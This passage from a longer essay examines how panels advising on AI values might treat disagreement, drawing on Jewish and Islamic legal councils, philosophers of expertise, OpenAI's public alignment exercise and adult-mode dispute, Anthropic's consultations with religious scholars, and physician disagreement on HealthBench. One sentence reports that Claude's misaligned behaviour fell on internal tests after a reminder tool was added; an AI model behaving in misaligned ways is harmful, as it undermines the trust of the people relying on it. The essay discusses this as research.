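A panel supervising AI that records its dissents for a later panel could also keep a list of plain mistakes. Rabbi Judah's reason for recording rejected opinions applies here too, since the list would help later panels recognize a mistake when someone repeats it. The list should include the claim that the Amman council required the heart to stop in every case, because someone will make that claim again.

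The lines just before these in the Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* concern Hillel and Shammai, the founders of two rival schools. The Mishnah includes opinions of theirs that the sages had overruled. It does so to teach later generations not to insist on their own opinions, since even the "fathers of the world" did not insist on theirs.

Eduyot also contains a story about who should follow a minority opinion. Akavia ben Mahalalel disagreed with his colleagues on four points of law and refused to give up his opinions. In *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 5 Mishnah 7*, the dying Akavia tells his son to give up all four. The son asks why Akavia never did so himself. Akavia replies that he and his opponents had each learned their opinions from many teachers, but his son had heard Akavia's side only from him. So Akavia could be right to hold an opinion that his son would be wrong to adopt, because they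 had different grounds for believing it.

### Six votes out of twenty-five

In Conservative Judaism, which considers Jewish law (*halakhah*) binding but open to development, a minority of the movement's law committee can establish an official position. The Rabbinical Assembly's *Committee on Jewish Law & Standards* describes the process. The committee has 25 voting rabbis and six nonvoting members (five lay representatives and a cantor). When a rabbi or an arm of the movement sends in a question, members write reasoned legal answers called responsa (*teshuvot*). Subcommittees discuss them, and the full committee usually hears each one at two separate meetings. A responsum that gets six votes becomes an official position of the movement, even if more members vote against it. Members may attach a dissent, but it has no official status.

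An answer fails only if at least 20 of the 25 rabbis withhold their support. Rabbis may vote for every answer they find sound, so the rule doesn't limit how many can pass. Even if each rabbi voted for only one, up to four incompatible answers could pass.

In December 2006 the committee voted on five responsa about homosexuality. The main practical questions were whether openly gay people could become rabbis and whether rabbis could hold commitment ceremonies for same-sex couples. In *Homosexuality, Human Dignity & Halakhah*, Dorff, Nevins and Reisner (2006) said yes to both. They read the Torah as forbidding only anal sex between men, and attributed the wider ban on intimacy to later rabbis. Jewish law allows respect for human dignity to override some prohibitions, and they argued that a rule condemning gay Jews to lifelong loneliness took away their dignity. They therefore set aside the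 rabbis' additions and kept the biblical ban.

Roth (2006), in *Homosexuality Revisited*, said no to both. He argued that nothing in the law, the science or the morality had changed since 1992, when the committee had last refused. He also warned against basing a far-reaching permission on academic theories about what Leviticus meant, because such theories come and go and established law is hard to undo. The third successful paper, *Same-Sex Attraction and Halakhah* (Levy, 2006), called for therapy to change people's orientation. The last two papers would have removed every restriction.

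| Responsum | Position | For | Against | Abstained | Official? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorff and colleagues | Allows gay clergy and ceremonies, keeps the biblical ban | 13 | 12 | 0 | Yes |
| Roth | Allows neither | 13 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Levy | Recommends therapy | 6 | 8 | 11 | Yes |
| Two other papers | Remove all restrictions | 7 each | – | – | No |

Two contradictory papers could each win 13 of 25 votes because one rabbi, Adam Kligfeld, voted for both. Dorff told the Jewish Journal, in *Why the Conservative movement endorsed gays* (2006), that at least one member had found both to be reasonable interpretations, and that law is "not a zero-sum game". Four other supporters of the permissive paper abstained on Roth's instead of opposing it.

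Levy's paper became official with six votes, fewer than were cast against it. It would have failed without Aaron Mackler, who had also voted for the permissive paper. Dorff, who voted against Levy's paper, said that the overwhelming majority of researchers thought sexual orientation couldn't be changed and that Levy had found one person who thought it could. A low threshold makes sense for rival readings of Leviticus but is a bad way to test whether a therapy works, and the rule has no separate procedure for factual claims.

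The two most liberal papers received more votes than Levy's but failed, because a majority of the committee had classed them as *takkanot*, enactments that change the law instead of interpreting it, and a takkanah needed 13 votes. The Forward's *Gay Issues Roil Rabbis In Advance Of Parley* describes the fight over an earlier version of this exception, quietly adopted by the movement's executive council, that required 20 votes for "momentous" decisions. Under either threshold, a majority that can decide which proposals need more than six votes regains much of the power that the six-vote rule gave to minorities.

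Four members resigned after the vote, including Roth and Levy, whose own papers had just become official. According to JTA's *What the Conservative Rulings on Homosexuality Really Mean*, Roth considered the reasoning of the permissive paper "outside the pale of acceptability". Nevins regretted the resignations but called them a principled objection. The resignations also show the limit of the whole approach. Members can live with a ruling they think is mistaken if they agree that a competent scholar could make that mistake. Roth didn't think so in this case, and more votes for the paper would not have changed his mind.

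### The local rabbi's choice

When contradictory rulings are in force in the Conservative movement, the congregation's rabbi, the *mara d'atra* or authority of the place, usually decides which applies. The rabbi considers the committee's positions and may depart from them if conditions warrant. Nevins writes in *Conservative Halakhah and Homosexuality* that after 2006 rabbis and synagogues could hold same-sex ceremonies and hire gay clergy but didn't have to. A couple refused a ceremony in one town might therefore get one in the next.

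Seminaries also made their own choices. The Ziegler School in Los Angeles announced at once that it would ordain gay rabbis. An official of the movement's Israeli seminary said his movement wouldn't be bound by the decision, although Nevins records in *LGBT Life and Halakhah* that the seminary eventually admitted gay students too. In 2012, according to the Arizona Jewish Post, the committee approved two forms of marriage ceremony for same-sex couples by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. The resignations had changed the committee's membership, so the count doesn't show how many members changed their minds.

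Some questions are outside the local rabbi's discretion. Tucker, a committee member who wrote in defence of its structure, says authority in the movement rests ultimately with the local rabbi, but the committee can propose a standard of practice that binds every rabbi once the Rabbinical Assembly's convention adopts it. Stein reports that there are four such standards, mostly about Jewish identity, and that violating one usually leads to expulsion. Congregations can probably accept different ceremonies more easily than different ideas of who is Jewish.

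### Using a validity threshold

An AI panel could borrow the six-vote rule by declaring an answer valid once enough members support it, even if they are a minority. In the earlier example, seven of the nine jurists follow Amman and two follow Makkah. If two votes are enough, both rulings are valid. Reversing the proportions would change the result of a majority vote, but both rulings would still be valid under the two-vote rule. A low threshold therefore makes the outcome depend less on how many jurists from each side are invited, though it can't help a ruling whose supporters aren't invited at all.

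The outcome depends heavily on how many votes the panel requires. The Conservative threshold of six votes out of 25 is 24%, and 24% of nine is 2.16, so a nine-member panel that copied that proportion would need three votes and would reject the Makkah ruling. But with a threshold of one, any member could make an eccentric opinion official. No formula gives the right number, but the developer can at least set it before anyone votes. The same document can also specify which questions need more votes, since the Conservative rabbis ended up arguing about that in the middle of a dispute.

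The law committee also votes on whole arguments. A member who supports Dorff and colleagues' responsum endorses its reasoning along with the permissions and limits that follow from it. An AI panel could similarly record, with each valid answer, the council or school it comes from and the reason for it. The chatbot could then say that the father has died "according to the Amman resolution", which is true whichever council is right. If the panel stored only verdicts, it could not explain why one answer is "yes" and another is "not yet".

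The developer then needs a rule for which answer each person gets. In both traditions the answer normally comes from the questioner's own community, through his school, his mufti or his rabbi. A chatbot belongs to no community, but it can ask the son which scholars his family follows and answer accordingly. If he doesn't know, it can explain both rulings and suggest that he ask his imam. The Rabbinical Assembly similarly tells readers not to treat its online collection of more than 350 responsa as a substitute for their local rabbi.

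Individuals can't each choose which opinion to follow when they need a shared answer. If a son follows the council in Amman and his sister follows the one in Makkah, they still have to agree on how to divide the same estate. Muslim jurists traditionally leave such cases to a judge, whose decision settles the dispute for the parties without proving the other opinion wrong.

### Shopping for a convenient ruling

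If several rulings are valid, people can pick whichever suits them. Muslim jurists have long worried about this, and their standard example is a marriage. The Hanafis allow an adult woman to marry without a guardian, and the Malikis don't require witnesses when the couple make the contract. A couple who married without a guardian or witnesses could cite a respected school for each omission, but neither school would accept the marriage. Jurists call such a combination *talfiq*, or patching. Keeping each answer with its reasoning helps, because a person who adopts a ruling also takes on its conditions.

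Jurists disagreed about whether a person may choose one lenient ruling. Some told ordinary Muslims to stay with a single school. Others cited a report from Aisha that her husband, the Prophet, chose the easier of two options unless it was sinful. In 1993 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy allowed people to adopt a lenient opinion if they had a real need for it and a legitimate purpose. The opinion couldn't be aberrant, and adopting it couldn't produce a forbidden combination of rulings from different schools.

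Conservative Judaism has the rabbi, not the congregant, choose between accepted answers. A congregant who dislikes the choice can join another synagogue, but that takes more effort than asking a chatbot the same question twice. The son could claim to follow Amman today and Makkah tomorrow, and the chatbot couldn't check which was true. This is a weakness of leaving the choice to the user, though perhaps not a serious one, because anyone who wants to pick whichever ruling suits them can already look up both.

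### Pressure from governments

The range of valid rulings is only as trustworthy as the councils that supply it. Each member state of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation nominates a scholar to the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, and scholars from outside those states can make up at most a third of its members. The member states fund the Academy, and the organisation's secretary general appoints the Academy's secretary general. The council can vote by a two-thirds majority to remove a member who publishes an opinion "weakening the Islamic position" on a matter of general Muslim concern, unless he retracts it or apologises. The Academy's collected resolutions open with forewords in which its officials thank the Saudi king and crown prince for their patronage.

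A scholar who depended on these people might well hesitate to rule against them, though none of this proves that a government has dictated a ruling. Sabry warns that rulings become questionable when jurists give way to financial or political pressure from the institutions that employ them, and he lists politicised membership among the problems of fiqh academies.

One reply to concerns about government influence is that the Academy's statute promises it full independence from member states. Another is that Muslims have long remembered jurists who kept their distance from rulers, such as Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, who by traditional accounts went to prison for refusing to become a judge. A third is that a government that pressures one council doesn't control the others. This reply is weaker for the two councils in the son's case, because both have their headquarters in Saudi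 Arabia. They still disagreed about brain death, which suggests that councils in the same country can reach different answers, at least on a question where the host government has little at stake.

An AI company has similar influence over its panellists if it picks them, pays them and decides whether to renew their contracts. It could give up some of this influence by appointing panellists for fixed terms and promising not to remove anyone for an opinion.

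### Who is left out of the range

An answer can't get six votes, or even two, unless someone with a vote supports it. Sabry lists the absence of women from fiqh academies among the obstacles to better rulings. Two of the 25 rabbis who voted in 2006, Susan Grossman and Pamela Barmash, were women. The policy the committee had confirmed in 1992 kept openly gay people out of the movement's rabbinical schools, so the people most affected by the decision had little chance of voting on it.

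Other groups are outside the range because the Academy decided to exclude them. In the 1980s it passed resolutions placing the Ahmadis, whom it calls Qadiyanis, and the Baha'is outside Islam. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but an Ahmadi who asked a chatbot built on the Academy's rulings for religious guidance would find no answers from his own scholars.

Jurists in both traditions reply that validity depends on competence. The acceptable answers are those that trained scholars can defend from the texts, and being affected by a ruling doesn't make someone a jurist. The Academy's statute does require it to represent the different schools. The Conservative committee hears lay representatives before it votes, and Dorff and colleagues attached a psychologist's review of the research on sexual orientation to their responsum. Dorff said that the two most liberal responsa, which failed to pass,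 would still be published as concurring opinions, and that rabbis could follow them on their own authority.

A council has good reason to deny a vote to someone who can't read the sources, but that doesn't justify denying one to a woman who can. The Ahmadi's case is harder, because the Academy's members think including his scholars would misrepresent Islam, while he thinks excluding them does so. A developer who can't resolve this disagreement can still label the range of answers accurately, as the rulings of two named councils rather than everything Islam allows.

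## Who has the last word: experts, the public or the company

Consensus conferences, private votes, majority rulings and councils with several valid answers all leave the decision to experts. People who hold the last of the five views doubt that experts should have it. They can accept that a jurist knows more Islamic law than the brain-dead man's son, and that a psychiatrist knows more about emotional dependence than the people who talk to a chatbot every night, and still deny that either expert should decide what everyone's chatbot treats as right.

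### Being right and being in charge

A surgeon who knows that an operation is a patient's best chance still needs the patient's consent. The political philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point about governments in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where his reply to a would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some answers to moral and political questions are better than others, and that some people are better at finding them, but denies that this gives those people the right to rule the rest. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

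In his view, power over people needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so no group can claim power because of its wisdom. He adds that educated people may share biases that nobody has noticed yet, which could cancel out the advantage of knowing more.

Estlund was writing about laws, which people can be forced to obey. A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ignore it or try another company's product. But in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week, and few of them could know that a panel had picked one side of a dispute for them. Estlund's argument probably allows a developer to let experts choose a default answer. It does mean, though, that citing the panel's qualifications is a poor reply to someone who accepts them but rejects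 the panel's values.

### Whether philosophers judge better

Other critics doubt that moral expertise exists, at least among moral philosophers, who most often claim it. David Archard, a philosopher who served on the British authority that licenses embryo research, argues in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) that philosophers test their theories against common-sense morality. They would reject a theory that implied cruelty for fun was fine, because everybody already knows it isn't. His argument doesn't depend on disagreement among philosophers or on doubts about whether morality is objective. Archard allows that philosophers may be better at working out a full and consistent set of judgments, but he thinks they shouldn't want other people to defer to them, because deference is hard to reconcile with personal autonomy and democracy.

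The argument is much weaker against jurists. A scholar who has read the Amman resolution knows something about it that the son doesn't, and common sense can't replace that knowledge. But if the panel's ethicist thinks it would be cruel to tell the son the ruling so bluntly, Archard would give her no more authority on that point than a thoughtful nurse or the son's aunt.

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise makes moral judgments less sensitive to the order in which dilemmas are presented. They gave pairs of dilemmas, in varying order, to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other,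 he can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people accept the diversion and condemn the push, but those who read about the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

The order of the cases shouldn't matter, but it changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor specialist knowledge of the problem reduced the effect. A panel organiser can address this with little effort by showing each member the answers in a different random order and repeating a few of them later.

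Peter Singer had defended moral expertise forty years earlier in *Moral Experts* (1972). He was answering philosophers who held that it was not their profession's job to tell people what to do. He argued that a sound moral judgment requires facts, clear concepts, valid reasoning and some effort to discount one's own interests. Someone trained in argument and able to spend the working week on the problem should therefore do better, on average, than someone with neither advantage. The later experiments don't refute this, because they show only that training fails to remove one bias. They didn't measure whether philosophers are better at catching a bad argument or noticing a consideration that others miss. People without philosophical training were just as easily swayed, so the results don't support giving them the decision either.

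### Dividing the work

Singer's case supports listening to experts, and Estlund objects to obeying them, so a developer could try to respect both. The political theorist Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose a society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. An arrangement better suited to a panel would have experts identify the defensible answers and let the public choose among them. For example, jurists would reject answers that misread either council, but keep the Amman ruling, the Makkah ruling and an answer that reports both.

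It is then unclear which public should choose. A random sample of the world's population has no better claim than the jurists to decide when a Muslim has died, and most of the sample would have no stake in the answer. Muslims have a better claim, and the son perhaps has the best one where only his own conduct is at issue. Asking a broad public makes more sense for a more general rule, such as whether a chatbot should mention that scholars disagree before it gives a ruling, because that affects users of every religion and none.

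The division also gives a lot of power to whoever makes it. If a panel considers only one answer defensible, the public has nothing to choose. The Conservative rabbis had this problem when a majority could reclassify a proposal and so raise the number of votes it needed.

### Asking a thousand people

AI companies have tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers selected proposals that had support across the voters' opinion groups, then trained a small model on the resulting list. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The new model was roughly as capable as one trained on the company's list and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. But the list left out proposals that split the voters,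 just as a unanimity filter on a rubric leaves out criteria that split the experts.

OpenAI has gone further with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) covers a February revision that drew partly on pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a larger exercise with roughly 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

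Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses, three written to represent different realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. They also gave reasons for their rankings, scored rubrics that OpenAI had prepared and wrote their own criteria.

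To find where the crowd departed from the Model Spec, OpenAI had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, use the Spec to rank the same responses. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure partly reflects how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec. The document is vague in places, and OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, so the model may have filled the gaps with what people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and notes that a different model might read the document differently.

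The company then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted a change, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported it. In the other, a model found patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and kept the ones that brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants seemed to want the chatbot to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read every response if the exercise grew much larger. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure they would recognise their own views in them.

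### Which disagreements changed the rules

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and said it would be less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces one change that OpenAI accepted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", which left unclear whether a speech supporting a particular candidate was general enough. The new rule allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid content that manipulates people by exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group.

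OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that many participants supported. One was for the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. The other was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed to do more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of what the company adopted and declined, and concludes that the final decision stays with the provider.

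OpenAI had a fair reason to overrule the crowd on political targeting. Participants judged one prompt at a time, and one letter written to suit one voter looks harmless. Nothing prompted them to consider a campaign that sends a different letter to each of ten million voters. But the company could have described that campaign and asked them again, roughly as a citizens' assembly gives its members evidence and time before asking for their views. Because it didn't, nobody knows whether the participants would have changed their minds.

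The exercise also looked for preferences that participants shared. OpenAI knew that participants disagreed, and wrote that some of their disagreements reflect cultural differences that no single default can satisfy. It left these for future research and suggested that a later version might produce several defaults for people with different values. So the exercise doesn't yet show how to handle questions that would split a panel of experts, because the participants were also divided and OpenAI worked on the points where they agreed.

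### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

Erotica came up again within two months, and this time experts had a say. On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of advisers who would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI would still make the decisions: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It had already consulted some of the members on parental controls, including which ones to build first and how to word a message to parents whose teenager might be in distress. In 2026 it credited the council with help on a feature that lets adults name someone to notify if they may need support.

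OpenAI chose the members of its Expert Council. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticises the selection in its headline. Leaving out a suicide prevention expert matters because families were already suing the company over suicides.

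Hours after the council's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). His reply is close to Estlund's question, with the company as the would-be boss. Altman also had some evidence of public support, since many participants in the August exercise had wanted the same policy.

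The council unanimously opposed OpenAI's plan for an erotic mode when the company briefed its members in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company had told them it meant to go ahead anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also reports that work continued despite the council's objections.

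The council's warning about minors was a factual prediction, and the evidence supports it. The Journal reported that OpenAI's system for estimating age had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have let in as many as 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The claim about dependence was also factual but harder to check. Whether adults should be free to risk becoming dependent is a normative question that expertise in psychology doesn't settle.

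The public supported allowing erotica for adults, but OpenAI itself gives this as its example of a preference that participants expressed without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. The council knew about these harms but had no special right to limit adults' freedom. An obvious next step would have been to show the council's evidence to the August participants.

### How the adult mode stalled

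OpenAI missed the December date and, in early March, postponed the launch without setting a new date. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users and still believed in treating adults like adults. He didn't mention the council. The Decoder reports that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay.

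Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that it was "on hold", according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons. Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees couldn't see how the project served the company's mission. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suspects this objection decided the matter. At the time the company faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

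The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests.

The council got the result it wanted, at least for now, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. OpenAI carried on for about two months after the warning and stopped once engineers, staff and investors had also objected. One sign of the council's influence is the company's promise to do long-term research, before it decides, on sexually explicit chats and on emotional attachment, which was the council's main worry. But some of the lawsuits were also about emotional attachment, so OpenAI had other reasons to study it.

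Outsiders know that the advisers objected only because the Journal reported it, and they can't easily tell which advisers objected. OpenAI's page about the council later listed six of the original eight members, leaving out Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski. The page doesn't explain why, and the omissions don't show that either of them resigned.

### Anthropic's conversations with religious scholars

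Anthropic has mostly asked its advisers about character. In autumn 2025 Christopher Olah, one of its founders, began contacting religious thinkers, and the company has since brought dozens of them to private meetings. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) mentions scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it wants to learn how good character forms and isn't trying to align Claude, its AI model, with any one tradition's worldview.

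People from rival traditions can discuss how character forms without ruling against one another, so these conversations are easier to hold than a council session on brain death. For the same reason, they don't resolve the contested questions. Claude still has to tell the son something about his father, and a mentor's advice on cultivating honesty doesn't settle which jurists to follow.

Anthropic describes one idea it tried after scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to betray their values. Researchers gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the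 reminder and how much from the pause. The company also says that it sought feedback from people in different traditions while writing Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's intended values, and that it hopes the newer conversations might inform the document. A scholar who took part couldn't tell from this whether her comments had changed the constitution.

Many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Elizabeth Dias, reports that the agreements covered Anthropic's unpublished research and that the company also wanted key parts of many conversations kept confidential. Companies have an ordinary reason to protect their research, but keeping the conversations confidential makes it harder for a participant to say in public that she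 objected and the company went ahead. Dias was still able to interview 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had been involved.

Their accounts suggest that influence ran in both directions. Anthropic's staff asked for moral guidance, but they also raised the possibility that Claude is conscious. Many of the people Dias spoke to arrived sceptical and left willing to take the idea seriously, and at least a few left convinced. Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar who wrote his dissertation on machine consciousness, noticed at a dinner in San Francisco that his hosts talked about Claude as if it were conscious. There is nothing wrong with informing advisers, but a company that picks its advisers, hosts them and teaches them about its product will find it hard to show afterwards that their views are independent.

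### Religion as a rule book

The anthropologist Webb Keane has a more basic objection to such consultations. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press article from October, he says that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book. That picture comes from scriptural religions, in practice the Abrahamic ones. If a company assumes that every religion contains moral principles it can extract, it will favour the traditions that look most like rule books and distort those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

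Keane's objection is especially strong against rubrics. A jurist's ruling is easy to turn into a criterion because it is already a written statement of what is permitted. Someone whose religion consists largely of rituals, or of a long relationship with a teacher, may have no such statement to offer. If she supplies one because the form has a box for it, the developer will have a criterion that members of her own community might not recognise. A panel could accept answers such as "ask your teacher, who knows your family" as substantive guidance.

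The same article quotes Altman as wanting ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Believers and scholars of religion reply that traditions contradict one another. The Amman and Makkah rulings, for example, differ, and nobody follows an average of the two.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, was more favourable. She attended an Anthropic meeting with Christians of several denominations and was impressed by how rigorously the company engaged with religion, compared with other technology companies she had talked to. Her testimony is good evidence about the quality of the discussion, but it doesn't address Keane's worries about what happens when a company turns such discussions into training, and about traditions that fit the format less well than Christianity. Anthropic hasn't listed the groups it consulted, so outsiders can't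 check which ones are missing.

### Famous experts as a safeguard

Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI models handle politics and breaking news, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that the choice of experts matters more than anything else in an evaluation. It says AI companies can't credibly grade their own work because they also decide which failures count and which results to publish. It doesn't trust large pools of ordinary raters with hard questions either, because it thinks the typical rater can't judge, for example, whether an answer about nuclear negotiations with Iran presents the strongest version of each side.

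The company looks for experts who can set their own views aside, and wants a mix of professions as well as opinions, so a former policymaker, a journalist and an academic might examine the same answer. It uses experts with public reputations built over decades rather than anonymous raters, and expects those reputations to make the experts hard to pressure. The experts then train language models to judge answers as they would.

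A well-known expert has more to lose from a corrupt judgment than an anonymous rater. But she may also have an audience that expects a particular opinion from her, which gives her a reason not to change her mind. Forum AI is confident that trained people can put their prior views aside. That is hard to reconcile with what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found about philosophers, though they tested a different profession on a different task. The company gives no results that would settle the question.

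Forum AI considers differences between its experts useful because each may catch what the others miss. It doesn't explain what it does when they still disagree. If a former diplomat and a journalist disagree about whether an answer is fair, the model trained on their judgments still has to produce a verdict, so someone has to decide whose judgment it should follow.

### What advisers can make a company do

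| Arrangement | Who selects | Power | Published advice | Recorded dissent | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public exercise | OpenAI, which also chose the prompts | Advisory | Rankings and reasons in a public dataset | Individual rankings, but no dissent from the final proposals | None, though OpenAI explained what it rejected |
| OpenAI's expert council | OpenAI | Advisory | The January objection came out through the press | None published | None announced |
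| Anthropic's consultations | Anthropic | Advisory | Anthropic's summary, with one idea it tested | None published | None announced |
| Forum AI's experts | Forum AI | Their judgments train automated judges | A description of the method | Not described | Not described |

In each case the organiser chooses who takes part, a problem NIH's consensus panels also had. The public exercise has the best record on the other points. Anyone can download the participants' rankings and reasons and check OpenAI's reading of them. OpenAI also gave the participants a written explanation of why it rejected two of their proposals, which is more than it has published in response to its own council.

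Advisers may be franker in private, and a company can show them unfinished work. These are reasons to keep a conversation private while it is going on, but they don't justify keeping the advice secret after the company has acted on it or rejected it. The FDA's committees manage to discuss drug companies' products in public and vote by name.

A binding vote would give a panel too much power over many normative questions, for Estlund's reasons. The council's members are accountable to nobody for limiting what adults may read, and OpenAI would still be the one in court if their decision caused harm. But if a company can ignore its advisers in private, they have little protection against being used for publicity.

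A company could adopt a rule between these. If a set share of the panel objects to a plan, the company may go ahead only after it publishes the objection and answers it. The panel would also need the right to release its objection itself if the company stalled. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in January 2026 either why it thought its advisers were wrong about dependence, or why adults should be free to take the risk even if the advisers were right. Research could test only the first of these explanations.

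## Telling reasonable disagreement from error

The five views differ first in how they interpret minority opinions. People who want a panel to keep talking, or to average its private ratings, expect much of the disagreement to be error that discussion can correct or averaging can cancel out. Those who publish dissents or accept several rulings think the minority may have a valid point. Even people who would take the final choice away from experts want clear mistakes removed first. A developer who misjudges whether a disagreement is reasonable may preserve a misreading as if it were a school of thought, or average away a considered objection.

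The RAND/UCLA disagreement test can show that a panel is split, and OpenAI's figure of 71 to 77% shows how often its clinicians agreed, but neither explains why experts disagree. Mistakes, missing information and differences of principle can be told apart by whether the disagreement lasts. Experts usually correct a mistake when they review their answers, and disagreement caused by missing information usually ends once someone supplies the facts, but people who differ on principle will probably differ again on similar questions.

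### Physicians on HealthBench

OpenAI had physicians mark whether chatbot answers in HealthBench, its medical evaluation, met 34 general criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of the pairs.

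Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance, which measures how much the marks differ from their average. Differences in physicians' overall leniency account for 2.4% of it, and differences in how often answers meet each criterion account for 15.8%. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%, called the residual.

General leniency accounts for only 2.4% of the variance, so a few harsh or careless graders are unlikely to cause most of the splits. Dropping the marks of seven outliers lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians could still have stable differences of outlook, since one who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about hedging looks average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians reading particular criteria differently, the criterion's share of the variance halved. That suggests these personal readings account for about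 8% of the variance, three times as much as general leniency.

The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement between graders and real differences between good and bad answers, because the model has no term for the case itself. The split rate gives a rough way to separate them. Two marks of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.5, and two identical marks have none, so graders who split 22% of the time produce a variance of about 0.11 within cases, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the variance, and about 23 of the 81.8 percentage points probably reflect differences between the answers.

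For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately agreed on what, if anything, was uncertain about the conversation. Graders split on 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that medicine had no clear answer. They split on 28.0% of the cases where the user had left out context or phrased something ambiguously. Uncertainty of this kind multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, and medical uncertainty multiplied them by 1.01.

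One likely reason hard medical questions didn't divide doctors more is that doctors can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. Of HealthBench's seven themes, hedging had the lowest split rate, at 19.2%, and asking for more context had the highest, at 30.0%. Medical ambiguity is also mostly doubt about facts. The labels don't identify questions on which physicians hold different values, so the result doesn't show that such questions are rare. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in whether graders split, so a developer who filled every information gap would still see most of the splits.

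### Why two graders are too few

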